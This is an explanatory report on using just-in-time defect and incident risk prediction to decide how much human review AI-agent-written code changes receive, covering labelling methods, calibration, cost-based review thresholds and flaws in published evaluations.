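# Using change-level risk prediction to decide how much oversight AI-written code changes receive

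## What change-level risk prediction is and why it is proposed for AI-written code

Change-level risk prediction estimates, when someone submits a change to a codebase, how likely that change is to cause harm later. Researchers have worked on it for more than twenty-five years, mostly under the name just-in-time defect prediction. A change is one proposed edit, submitted as a whole. Developers call it a commit, a pull request or, at Meta, a diff, and they say it has landed when it merges into the shared code. Nearly every significant change has had to pass a colleague's review before landing. AI coding agents are programs, built on language models, that write, test and submit code largely by themselves, and they now produce changes faster than colleagues can read them.

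Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that in one year the significant lines of code in each human-landed change rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of that growth to agents. If both figures describe the same body of changes, each developer was submitting about three times as much code for review as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Reviewers' workload may have grown even more than the volume of code, since Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite evidence that AI-generated contributions need more rounds of review than human-written ones.

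The case for risk prediction starts with how few changes do harm. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas et al., 2026) found that about 5% of the changes going to production at Amazon's Prime Video led to a recorded incident. Under a blanket rule, such as full review for every AI-assisted change, reviewers spend most of their effort on the other 95%. If a risk score could separate the two groups even roughly, reviewers could read less and still catch much of the harm.

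### One change from submission to landing

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to change how the checkout retries a failed card payment. The agent edits 60 lines across three files, writes a test and submits the result. This is an agent change even if the developer is listed as its author. The shop's servers compile the code, run the standard tests and compute a risk score, a single number that ranks the change by risk among all the changes that week. Routing means using that score and some fixed rules to choose the oversight the change receives.

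A change with a low score might land automatically, before any human review. A change with a middling score might get more machine testing, such as a longer test run or a session of fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed inputs until something crashes. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme of this kind, although it scores a project's whole day of changes rather than each change separately. A higher score could send the retry code to an expert who has worked on payments before, and the highest scores might require the owner of the payment service to sign off. The fixed rules can override the score. Many companies, for example, would want a person to approve any edit to payment code, even one with a low score.

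### From telephone switches to code freezes

Audris Mockus and David Weiss published an early model of this kind at Bell Labs in 2000, for telephone switch software. It scored modification requests, each of which could bundle many changes, using inputs such as the number of files and subsystems touched. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) applied the prediction to individual changes and tested it on six open-source and five commercial projects. Older tools flagged whole files or packages, sometimes long after the edit that broke them, when nobody remembered why the code looked as it did. "Just-in-time" meant warning the author when the change was submitted, while they still remembered their reasoning.

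Companies then began using the scores during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when they let few or no changes land. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta first left the decision to release engineers, later had experts list the risky parts of the codebase, and finally scored each change so that safer ones could land. *DRS-OSS* (2025) is an open-source scoring tool intended for test selection and review routing as well as for freezes. Mockus, who co-wrote the 2013 study and both Meta papers, has worked on risk prediction for software ranging from telephone switches to agent-written code.

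### What goes into the score

Kamei and colleagues used fourteen inputs in five groups, and later predictors mostly build on the same stock:

- **Size:** lines added, lines deleted, and the length of the files before the edit.
- **Spread:** how many files, directories and subsystems the change touches, and how evenly.
- **Purpose:** whether the change is itself a bug fix.
- **History:** how many developers have worked on these files, how recently anyone changed them, and how many separate earlier changes last touched them.
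- **Experience:** how many changes the author has made, with extra weight for recent ones and a separate count for the same subsystem.

Entropy measures how evenly a change is spread across files. It is calculated as *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each file's share of the modified lines. If the agent's 60 lines are split 30, 20 and 10 across its three files, *H* is 1.46, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three files. If all 60 lines were in one file, *H* would be 0. Developer experience is an awkward input for an agent's change, because the developer whose name is on the change may have written none of it.

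History matters because people tend to judge risk by size. *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (Yu, Cogo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reviewer with three requests waiting, who saves her attention for the largest and approves a ten-line fix with little scrutiny. The ten lines don't show that the file has a long record of bugs, or that the junior developer who wrote the fix has never changed that file before.

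Counts of this kind don't measure what the code does. A change that adds only comments cannot bring down a service, but a model without access to the change's text may flag it because an earlier change to the same file caused an incident. Abreu and colleagues therefore trained language models on the title, the test plan and the code. Kurup and colleagues took every input from the change alone, leaving out the author's record, to avoid profiling employees and to score new projects that have no history.

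### Where the labels come from

A predictor learns from past changes labelled harmful or harmless. Most research labels come from SZZ, an algorithm named after the initials of its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005) describes the method, which works backwards from fixes. SZZ finds fixes by searching the project's log messages for bug numbers and words like "fixed". It checks each number against the bug database, because some numbers don't refer to bugs, such as the year in a message about updating copyrights to 2004. It then takes the lines that the fix altered or deleted and finds the earlier change that last touched each one.

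In one worked example, the fix for bug 42233 changes three lines, last edited on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June 2003. A user had reported the bug on 3 April, which rules out the two later edits. SZZ therefore labels the February change, to a line that divides by zero, as bug-inducing.

The method takes little effort but makes many mistakes. Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, ran the basic version on 79 Java fixes whose developers had named the change at fault. It found 66% of those changes, but only 28% of the changes it flagged were at fault. One reason is that the fix may edit different code from the change that caused the bug. If someone renames a function but forgets to update a caller, the fix edits the caller, whose history doesn't lead back to the renaming. A fix that only adds lines, such as a missing check, leaves nothing to trace. Higo, Kondo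 and colleagues (2026), in *SZZBench*, built 14 artificial histories with fixes of that kind, and none of the nine SZZ set-ups they ran produced a label for any of them. Artificial histories cannot show how often this happens in real projects.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traced faults more accurately on the same 79 cases, with 77% precision and 78% recall at about 17 cents a run. Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the cause is ambiguous. In four cases, one change introduced a latent fault and a later change triggered it, so either could be considered the cause. Still, a predictor trained on basic SZZ labels may be learning from a list of fault-causing changes that is mostly wrong.

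SZZ labels also arrive late, because someone must find and fix a bug before SZZ can label the change that introduced it. For open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, Kato and colleagues cite a median of 324 days from a bug's introduction to its fix. Reverts, in which engineers undo a landed change, provide labels sooner, and they need no tracing because the version history records which change was undone. But engineers also revert changes for reasons other than faults, and they fix many faulty changes without reverting them.

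Labels based on incident records mark changes that caused real damage. Kurup and colleagues started with 377 post-incident reports in which Prime Video engineers had documented a failure caused by a change. They used a language model to extract the changes named in the reports and had experts check the links for 2024. Strict filtering left 149 risky changes to learn from. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), conducted at an unnamed large company, covers only outages that engineers could trace to one landed change. Labels of this kind therefore miss outages caused by the interaction of two individually harmless changes.

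### Reading the score

The simplest predictors use logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This number looks like a probability but often isn't one. Kamei and colleagues called a change risky if it scored above 0.5, but a score of 0.5 from their model does not mean even odds, because they trained it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless changes, while harmful ones are a minority in practice. Meta expresses its score as a percentile, so a threshold of P5 admits only the safest 5% of changes. A percentile ranks changes but doesn't give the chance that any of them will fail. A score gives that chance only if it is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 5% of the changes scored at 5% prove harmful.

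A small invented example shows how to judge a predictor's ranking of changes. Twenty changes land in a week and four prove harmful, a base rate of 20%. The predictor had ranked all twenty from riskiest to safest, and the harmful ones were ranked 1, 3, 6 and 13.

| Changes reviewed, riskiest first | Review budget | Harmful changes found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 100% | 25% |
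| 4 | 20% | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 30% | 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 13 | 65% | 4 | 31% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 4 | 20% | 100% |

Precision is the share of flagged changes that are harmful. Recall at a budget is the share of all harmful changes that a team catches when it can flag only a fixed share of changes. Abreu and colleagues compare this recall with chance. Holding back a random 20% of changes would catch 20% of the harmful ones on average, while their ranking catches 50% at the same budget. The budget can also account for reading time. Kamei and colleagues measure effort in modified lines, so one change of 2,000 lines uses as much of the budget as forty changes of 50 lines each.

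AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the whole ranking in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful change ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 4 × 16 = 64 such pairs, and the harmful change ranks higher in 16 + 15 + 13 + 7 = 51 of them, so the AUC is 0.80. Despite this fairly high AUC, the ranking misses half the harmful changes at a 20% budget.

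AUC also does not reflect the base rate of harmful changes, whereas precision does. If one change in five is harmful, a predictor that flags 60% of harmful changes and 10% of harmless ones is right in 60% of its flags. If one in a hundred is harmful, the same predictor is right in only about 6% of its flags, even though it distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones equally well.

### Defects, incidents, rejections and effort

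"Risk" can refer to several outcomes, and a predictor trained on one may be of little use for another. A defect is any fault that somebody later fixes, however trivial. An incident is a production failure serious enough to go on record. A misspelt label on an online shop's settings page is a defect but not an incident, while a wrong timeout in a configuration file can cause an incident by stopping every sale. Rates of the same outcome also differ widely between projects. Śliwerski and colleagues traced later fixes to 11.4% of file revisions in Eclipse, a programming environment, and to 41.5% in the browser project Mozilla.

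Rejection by reviewers is easier to observe than either, but it is a less reliable sign of harm. Kamalı and colleagues note that project owners also weigh whether a contribution has enough tests and fits the project's goals. Owners can therefore reject code that works. Rejected changes are never merged, so nobody finds out what damage they would have done. Training a model on rejections also teaches it to flag what reviewers already notice, but a second check is most useful for finding the faults they miss.

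Review effort is the work of reviewing a change, measured in lines, hours or rounds of comments. Renaming a function across 200 files is tedious to check but nearly harmless, while a one-line change to the payment retry code takes a minute to read and could charge customers twice. Predicting effort helps a team allocate its reviewers' time, but to decide whether to merge a change without review, the team needs to predict defects or incidents.

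## The cost arithmetic: when routing beats reviewing everything or nothing

Four quantities decide whether a change is worth reviewing. Let *p* be the probability that the change does harm, *L* the loss if it does, *c* the cost of a review, and *d* the share of harmful changes that review stops. If the change lands unreviewed, the expected loss is *pL*. If someone reviews it first, the organisation pays *c* for certain and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average, because reviewers miss some faults. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

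*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Rearranging gives a break-even probability, *p*\* = *c*/(*dL*). A change is worth reviewing only if its probability of causing harm is above *p*\*. If a review costs $100 (*c*) and stops half of harmful changes (*d* = 0.5), and a harmful change costs $20,000 (*L*), then *p*\* is 100/(0.5 × 20,000), or 1%. The cost of review should include the delay to the change as well as the reviewer's time.

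### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A company lands 10,000 changes, of which 100 are harmful, and *c*, *d* and *L* are as above.

| Policy | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Harmful changes that get through | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | $1.00m | 50 | $1.00m | $2.00m |
| Review nothing | 0 | $0 | 100 | $2.00m | $2.00m |
| Review a random 10% | 1,000 | $0.10m | 95 | $1.90m | $2.00m |
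| Review the top 10%, holding 60% of harmful changes | 1,000 | $0.10m | 70 | $1.40m | $1.50m |
| Review the top 10%, holding 27.9% of harmful changes | 1,000 | $0.10m | 86 | $1.72m | $1.82m |

The first three policies cost the same because the average change has a 1% chance of doing harm, which is exactly the break-even probability. The $500,000 saving in the fourth row therefore comes entirely from the ranking. Adams and colleagues report the 60% figure for Meta's predictor. The 27.9% comes from an earlier model that Abreu and colleagues tested at Meta, and its weaker ranking reduces the saving to about $180,000.

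Routing is the cheapest policy only when the loss per harmful change falls within a certain range. In the main case, routing stops 30 harmful changes for $100,000, so it beats reviewing nothing only if each harmful change costs more than about $3,300. Reviewing the other 9,000 changes would cost $900,000 and stop 20 more harmful changes, which is worth doing once a harmful change costs more than $45,000. With the weaker ranking, this range narrows to between about $7,200 and $25,000.

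Herbold (2019), in *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction*, derived such ranges in general form. The model adds up the costs of introducing the predictor, running it and reviewing what it flags, then the losses from defects that the predictor misses and from those that reviewers miss. In its simplest version every review costs the same, every defect costs the same, and each defect sits in one item. Prediction then beats both extremes if

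(TP + FP)/(TP × *d*) < *L*/*c* < (TN + FN)/(FN × *d*),

where TP and FP count the harmful and harmless items that the predictor flags, and FN and TN count the harmful and harmless items that it does not. The example gives 1,000/(60 × 0.5) ≈ 33 on the left and 9,000/(40 × 0.5) = 450 on the right. Multiplied by the $100 cost of a review, these are the same $3,300 and $45,000.

In this version, if flagged changes are harmful more often than unflagged ones, routing beats reviewing everything or nothing for some range of ratios of loss to review cost. Almost any predictor that beats chance meets that condition, so it is more useful to ask how wide the range is and whether the organisation's own ratio falls inside it.

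Herbold also simulated predictors of varying accuracy on files from 15 Apache projects. In most projects, a predictor with high recall could save money even if fewer than 25% of its flags were correct. Zeppelin, where about 23% of the files were defective, needed higher precision. Herbold concluded that no fixed level of precision or recall determines whether a predictor is successful.

The ranges are only a first check, because they leave out the costs of introducing and running the predictor. They also use the same average loss for every defect, since Herbold knew of no study linking a defect's cost to features of the code. Many defects span several files, and the ranges shifted considerably when Herbold counted a defect as predicted only if the predictor had flagged every file involved.

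The share of harmful changes that review stops, *d*, is also uncertain, and the trials of added oversight described later provide evidence about it. The case for routing depends less on *d* than the case for full review does. In the example, reviewing everything beats reviewing nothing only if review stops more than half of the harmful changes. Reviewing only the top 10% beats reviewing nothing if review stops more than about 8% of the harmful changes in that group, because changes in the group are six times as likely as average to do harm.

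### Why most flagged changes are harmless

In the main case, 940 of the 1,000 flagged changes are harmless, so the flags have a precision of only 6%. Precision falls as harmful changes become rarer, and with only 100 to find here, even a perfect ranking would reach just 10%. Review pays for itself when at least 1% of the reviewed changes are harmful, and the flagged changes are well above that threshold, while the 9,000 unflagged changes are below it at about 0.4%.

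The same thing happens with real data. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which agent-written changes would take the most effort to review. It ranked changes of fewer than 51 lines very well, with an AUC of 0.96. But when it flagged the top fifth of these small changes, only 3.5% of the flags were correct, because so few small changes need much effort.

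False alarms still cause problems if they change how people review. *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (2020) counts the false alarms a developer meets before the first real defect, and cites other researchers' warning that developers ignore tools that raise too many. If the 60 harmful changes in the example were scattered evenly among the 1,000 flagged ones, a reviewer would read about 15 harmless changes before reaching the first harmful one. Reviewers who start to skim will stop fewer faults, which lowers *d* and therefore the saving.

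A threshold chosen by a standard accuracy measure may not reflect these costs. Kurup and colleagues preferred catching risky changes to avoiding false alarms, because a missed incident costs more than an unnecessary review. But they chose their cut-off, a score of 0.2, by maximising F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which gives the two equal weight. If their scores were calibrated and review stopped half of all harmful changes, 0.2 would be the right cut-off only if an incident cost ten times as much as a review. An outage during a live football match probably costs far more than ten reviews. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 gained little recall for a disproportionate loss of precision, but preventing a few more outages could justify many unnecessary reviews. Kurup and colleagues list setting the threshold by business impact among the obstacles to adoption.

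### More than one kind of oversight

The same reasoning works for a choice among several kinds of oversight. If option *i* costs *c*ᵢ and stops a share *d*ᵢ of harmful changes, its total expected cost is *c*ᵢ + *p*(1 − *d*ᵢ)*L*, and the best option is the one with the lowest total. Moving from option 1 to a more expensive option 2 pays when *p* exceeds (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/((*d*₂ − *d*₁)*L*). Here is another invented example, again with a loss of $20,000:

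| Oversight | Cost | Harmful changes stopped | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | $0 | 0% | below 0.25% |
| Extra machine testing | $10 | 20% | 0.25% to 1.5% |
| Ordinary review | $100 | 50% | 1.5% to 5% |
| Expert review | $300 | 70% | above 5% |

Ordinary review was worthwhile for changes with a risk above 1% when the only alternative was no oversight. With the tests as another option, that threshold rises to 1.5%, because the tests already stop a fifth of the harmful changes for a tenth of the price of ordinary review. Expert review stops another 20 percentage points of the harmful changes but costs $200 more than ordinary review, so it is worthwhile only for the riskiest changes.

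### Spending a fixed review budget

An organisation often has too few reviewers to check every change above the threshold. It should then rank changes by *p* × *L* × *d*/*c*, the loss prevented per dollar of review, and work down the list until the budget runs out. It should stop earlier if the ratio falls below 1, because further review would cost more than it saves.

Suppose a 900-line change has a 4% chance of doing harm and costs $500 to review, while a 30-line change has a 2% chance and costs $50. With the same loss and stopping rate as before, the ratio is 0.8 for the larger change and 4 for the smaller one. The smaller change should be reviewed first even though it is half as likely to do harm, and the larger one is not worth reviewing at that price.

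This ranking requires an estimate of how much effort each review will take. Dao and colleagues measured effort by the number of reviews and comments, and defined the top fifth of agent changes as high-effort. When their predictor flagged 20% of changes at submission, it found 69% of the high-effort ones. Its AUC was 0.96 on later changes, but 0.83 on repositories it had not seen in training. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) used the same public collection of changes in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, but tried to predict the number of comments and the time to merge. Information available at submission explained only a modest share of the variation in each. Teams may therefore be able to identify in advance which changes will take the most effort to review, but not how much effort each one will take.

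Researchers usually simplify by measuring review cost in modified lines, as Kamei and colleagues did, and treating *L* and *d* as the same for every change. Ranking changes by loss prevented per dollar then becomes ranking them by probability per line. Measures built on this idea are called effort-aware. The most common is the share of harmful changes found by reading 20% of the modified lines. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) notes that there is "nothing magical" about 20%, but *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) still uses it.

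Another effort-aware measure, Popt, covers every review budget at once. It is 1 minus the area between the predictor's curve and that of a perfect ordering, where each curve plots the share of harmful changes found against the share of lines read. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) points out that doubling Popt does not double the benefit. It adds that a measure based on probability per line may favour a different predictor from one based on probability alone.

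Dividing by lines also moves many small items to the top of the ranking. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2019) gives the example of a project with 2,000 modules, 40 of them defective. There, 20% of the effort covers 600 modules and finds 10 of the defective ones. A reviewer has to open each of those 600 modules and work out what it does, and a line count leaves out the fixed amount of time this takes per module.

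Bludau and Pretschner (2024) argue in *Rethinking Effort Awareness* that effort-aware evaluations ignore the order in which changes arrive, and so make predictors look more useful than they are. A team has to decide about today's changes without waiting to rank them against next month's. The study instead measures how much work a team could skip while still reviewing 95% of defective changes. On average, the predictors tested would let a team skip 46% of the harmless changes, but only 20% of the avoidable effort.

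At the invented company, those rates would mean 5,441 reviews and a total cost of about $1.59m, slightly more than reviewing the top 10%. A larger share of changes is worth reviewing when each harmful change costs more. If a harmful change cost $100,000 instead of $20,000, the same policy would cost $5.8m, compared with $7.1m for reviewing the top 10% and $6.0m for reviewing everything.

### When the score has to be a true probability

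If all changes cost the same to review and would do equal damage if faulty, a team with a fixed review budget only needs scores that rank the changes correctly by risk. Doubling every score would leave the same 1,000 changes at the top. But the threshold rule compares each score with *p*\*, so doubling the scores would send many changes to review that are not worth reviewing.

Training on balanced data, as Kamei and colleagues did, distorts scores far more than that. If 1% of real changes are harmful and the model is otherwise accurate, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1%. In the worked example, a change with that score would be at the break-even point.

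When some changes take more effort to review than others, using a fixed review budget well also takes more than ranking them correctly by probability of harm. Suppose one change has 200 lines and a 4% chance of harm, and another has 40 lines and a 1% chance. The second is riskier per line. A predictor that scored them at 40% and 5% would rank their probabilities correctly, but dividing those scores by lines would put the first change ahead. Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025) note in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* that effort-aware rankings assume calibrated scores, and that researchers seldom check the calibration.

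One study tested three predictors on changes from two open-source projects, Qt and OpenStack, where 8% and 13% of changes were defective. It grouped the predictions by score and compared each group's average score with the share of its changes that were defective. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. For DeepJIT, a neural network that reads the code and the commit message, the error was 33% on Qt and 35% on OpenStack, mostly because its scores were too high. For CodeBERT4JIT, which builds on a pre-trained language model, it was 8% and 12%. LApredict, a logistic regression that relies mainly on the number of added lines, had the smallest errors, 3% and 9%.

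A predictor with low calibration error is not necessarily useful. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, LApredict flagged only 2.4% of the defective changes in Qt. A model that gave every change a score equal to the base rate would have no calibration error, but its scores could not be used to rank changes by risk.

Shahini and colleagues then tried to correct the scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's raw output into a probability, using past changes held back from training. This cut DeepJIT's error to about 2% on both projects and helped CodeBERT4JIT, but made almost no difference to LApredict. It also pushed the scores for defective changes below 0.5, which they regard as a complication because a cut-off of 0.5 would then flag almost nothing. This matters little for a cost-based threshold, because break-even is often far below 0.5.

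Coarse grouping at the bottom of the scale is a more serious problem. In their main results, Shahini and colleagues divided the scale into 15 groups. If the groups are equally wide, the lowest covers 0 to 6.7%. A predictor could look well calibrated in that group and still fail to separate changes with a 0.5% risk from changes with a 3% risk. An organisation that wants to use a break-even threshold of 1% therefore has to check its scores around 1%.

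Good ranking is weak evidence of good calibration. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 kinds of classifier on 36 datasets of files, classes and functions. The correlation between AUC, a measure of ranking, and calibration error was only −0.26, so classifiers that ranked better tended to be slightly better calibrated, with many exceptions. The paper advises checking probabilities again before using them in a different project.

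Cut-offs do not transfer easily between projects either. Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh, in *Exploring the Notion of Risk in Code Reviewer Recommendation*, used a risk threshold to decide which changes should go to expert reviewers. In Roslyn, a compiler project, changing the threshold affected the results across the whole range from 0 to 1. In Kubernetes only values up to 0.3 had any effect, and in the programming language Rust only values up to 0.1. A cut-off of 0.5 copied from Roslyn would therefore fall outside the useful range in the other two.

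Conformal prediction gives each change a set of possible labels ("harmful", "harmless" or both) instead of a probability. It uses past changes to make the sets large enough to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 95%, provided new changes resemble the old ones. A set with both labels gives no guidance, so the method is useful only when it can narrow the set to one label.

*An Empirical Study on Just-in-time Conformal Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Metzger and Pohl, 2024) applied conformal prediction to two neural networks, DeepJIT and CC2Vec, on the Qt and OpenStack data. The method could guarantee correctness with 95% probability for only 27% of DeepJIT's predictions and 9% of CC2Vec's. If a team let changes skip review only with that guarantee, people would still have to review at least 73% of all changes.

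The method also filtered out up to 86% of the harmful changes that DeepJIT had wrongly passed, and up to 100% of those that CC2Vec had wrongly passed. The 100% figure is less impressive because the method withheld its guarantee from 91% of CC2Vec's predictions. A 95% guarantee is also a loose standard when 1% of changes are harmful, since calling every change harmless would be right 99% of the time.

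### Unlikely but expensive changes

Even a perfectly calibrated probability leaves out the size of the loss. Suppose one agent rewrites text on a shop's settings page, with a 10% chance of a mistake that would cost $500, and another edits the payment code, with a 0.5% chance of a fault that would cost $1m. Ranking by probability would put the settings page first. But if a review costs $100 and catches half of the faults, reviewing the settings page would prevent an average loss of only $25, while reviewing the payment change would prevent $2,500, 25 times the cost of the review.

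An average loss can hide such cases. In the worked example, the $2.0m total could consist of 99 harmful changes at $10,000 each and one at $1.01m. Compared with reviewing nothing, routing saves $700,000 if the expensive change is among the flagged 10%, but only $200,000 if it isn't. Recall is 60% either way, because it measures the share of harmful changes that are flagged, whatever they cost.

A predictor can partly account for consequences. Abreu and colleagues trained theirs on severe incidents instead of all defects, and its inputs include whether the code belongs to a critical service. Meta also holds back a larger share of changes when the stakes are higher, from the riskiest 5% at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix a failure, to the riskiest 50% around Black Friday. This fits the threshold rule, in which doubling the loss halves the break-even probability.

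For the most sensitive code, however, the break-even probability may be too low for any score to be reliable. If a harmful change would cost $1m, the break-even probability is 0.02%, or one harmful change in 5,000. A company would need records of many thousands of payment changes to find out whether its predictor could distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 0.03% risk. Having a person review every payment change is simpler and, at that level of loss, probably cheaper. The same reasoning applies to permissions, where a one-line edit can expose every customer's records. For regulated code, the law may require a person's approval whatever the probability of harm.

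Meta has fixed rules that exclude employee-written changes from its automated review if the code falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, or needs additional reviews.

Rules also have drawbacks. Abreu and colleagues report that when Meta relied on experts to list risky parts of the codebase, the list reflected the experts' perception of risk, needed constant manual updates and covered every file on a listed path. A short list of rules is easier to maintain, and it can set a minimum level of oversight that a high risk score can raise. For example, a rule could require human review of every payment change, however low its score, and a high score could send the change to an expert instead of an ordinary reviewer.

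## Tests of prediction accuracy on past changes

A team can safely test a predictor on its own past changes by training it on the older ones, scoring the newer ones and comparing those scores with what happened after the newer changes landed. Abreu and colleagues, for example, trained Meta's models on changes from January 2022 to early May 2023 and tested them on changes from July to early October 2023. They chose the models' settings using a smaller, separate set of changes.

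The result is informative only if the test resembles real use, and many published tests do not.

### How a test can flatter a predictor

Many studies split the changes at random instead of by date. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers shuffle the changes into ten groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been the test set once. The predictor therefore learns from changes made after the ones it is tested on. Suppose a developer rewrites an online shop's payment code in twenty small changes over a fortnight, and half of them prove faulty. A random split puts some of the twenty in the training set and the rest in the test set, so a predictor can score well by recognising that fortnight's work. It couldn't do this in real use, because nobody would know yet that any of the twenty were faulty.

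In *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.796 for the neural network DeepJIT on the Qt project with cross-validation, but 0.714 when they trained it on earlier changes and tested it on later ones. The datasets for the two tests cover similar years but are not identical, so the way the data was split may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers also rebalance their data, usually by deleting harmless changes until harmful ones are no longer rare. This can help a model learn, but rebalancing the test set inflates precision. In the earlier example, where one change in a hundred was harmful, about 6% of the predictor's flags were correct. If half the test set were harmful, 86% would be correct. Kamei and colleagues had much lower precision on Mozilla than an earlier study. One reason they give is that the earlier study counted 29.9%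 of its changes as harmful, compared with 5% of theirs.

Wrong labels can make a predictor look more or less accurate than it is. Random errors make a good predictor look worse, because some of its correct flags count as mistakes. But SZZ's errors are probably not random. Because it traces fixes back line by line, it is much more likely to wrongly label a change as the source of a bug if the change adds 2,000 lines than if it adds 20. A predictor that gives large changes high scores will match some of these wrong labels, and those matches will count as correct predictions.

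Recent changes are a further problem, because a change with a fault that nobody has found yet counts as harmless. In the six projects that Zeng and colleagues studied, the median time from a fault's introduction to its fix ranged from 243 to 526 days. They left out the most recent changes for this reason.

### The 2013 baseline

Later studies often compare their results with those of Kamei and colleagues, who used more than 250,000 changes from eleven projects. Kamei and colleagues balanced only the training data, but they split the changes into training and test sets at random.

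On average, their logistic regression found 64% of harmful changes, and 34% of the changes it flagged were harmful. They also report that it classified 68% of all changes correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness here because only about 20% of changes in the open-source projects were harmful, so calling every change in those projects harmless would have been about 80% accurate.

The average open-source project in the study received 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 were harmful. The model flagged 3.4 changes a day, 1.3 of them correctly. Developers would have had to look closely at 36% of changes to find 67% of the harmful ones. That is nearly twice what they would have found by picking the same number at random, but they would still have missed a harmful change roughly every day and a half.

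The advantage disappeared when Kamei and colleagues took reading time into account. With a review budget of 20% of all modified lines, working down the list from the riskiest change found only 5% of harmful changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, whereas random picks would find 20%. Large changes tend to get high scores, and a few of them can use up the budget. A second model, trained to predict harm per modified line, found 28% in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones.

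Some inputs had opposite effects in different projects. Changes to files that nobody had edited for a long time were less risky in the open-source projects but riskier in two of the five commercial ones. Changes by more experienced developers were less risky in three open-source projects and riskier in two others, perhaps because experienced developers take on harder work. A company therefore cannot assume that weights fitted to another company's history will suit its own changes.

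### Do deep models beat simple ones?

Researchers hoped that neural networks such as DeepJIT, published in 2019, could do better than counts of files and lines by learning from the code itself. *CC2Vec* (2020) describes a network that encodes added and removed code separately, then compares them. Combining this network with DeepJIT raised the AUC from 0.768 to 0.822 on Qt and from 0.751 to 0.809 on OpenStack.

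Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn (2021), in *JITLine*, found that CC2Vec's training data in that test had included the test changes, though without their labels. A team could not do this in practice, because future changes do not exist when the model is trained. With the test changes removed from training, CC2Vec's F1 fell by 38.5% on OpenStack and 45.7% on Qt. The paper's simpler method had an F1 at least 26% to 38% higher than the neural networks and ran 70 to 100 times faster.

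Zeng and colleagues found that DeepJIT's published program replaced the code in each changed file with the same fixed label, for up to ten files. The network could therefore learn only the number of changed files from this input. When they restored the real code, the AUC fell from 0.796 to 0.772 on Qt and from 0.745 to 0.715 on OpenStack.

*Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* then reports a test on 310,370 changes collected from six projects, with models trained on earlier changes and tested on later ones. DeepJIT and CC2Vec both had an average AUC of about 0.71, and logistic regression on Kamei's fourteen inputs had 0.67. LApredict, whose only input was the number of added lines, had the highest average, 0.72, and came first in four of the six projects. Training it took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 15 minutes for CC2Vec.

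LApredict's AUC was also identical whether it trained on the project itself or on the other five, because a logistic regression with one input can only sort changes by that input. The winning predictor in effect sorted changes by size, which requires no training.

That does not prove that size is the best guide to risk. The labels came from SZZ, which may be biased towards labelling large changes as the source of defects, and AUC does not account for the time it takes to read those changes. In *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022), DeepJIT did worse than models based on counts in all six projects on every measure except the share of defects found by reading 20% of the lines, where it did about 10% better on average. A team short of reviewers might care most about that measure.

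Newer models have outperformed LApredict. *CCRep* (2023) used a language model pre-trained on code and scored 5.6% higher than LApredict on average, and more than 7% higher than DeepJIT and CC2Vec. *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024) combined a simple model based on counts with a neural network that processes the text of the change, and reports significant gains over earlier predictors. But a higher score could mean that a model uses the meaning of a change, or only that it has found a better proxy for the change's size.

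### Whether language models use the content of a change

In *ReDef*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) investigated this question after building a dataset with more reliable labels. They searched 22 large C and C++ projects, including Linux and Chromium, for reverts whose messages identified the change being undone. They kept only changes confined to a single function. They then had the language model GPT-4o judge the evidence for each change three times, and kept the change only if GPT-4o attributed the revert to a fault every time. This left 3,164 defective changes out of 6,257 candidates.

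A change counted as clean only if someone later edited the same function and none of the next few commits to that function mentioned a problem such as a regression or a bug fix. After a similar check by GPT-4o, 10,268 clean changes remained.

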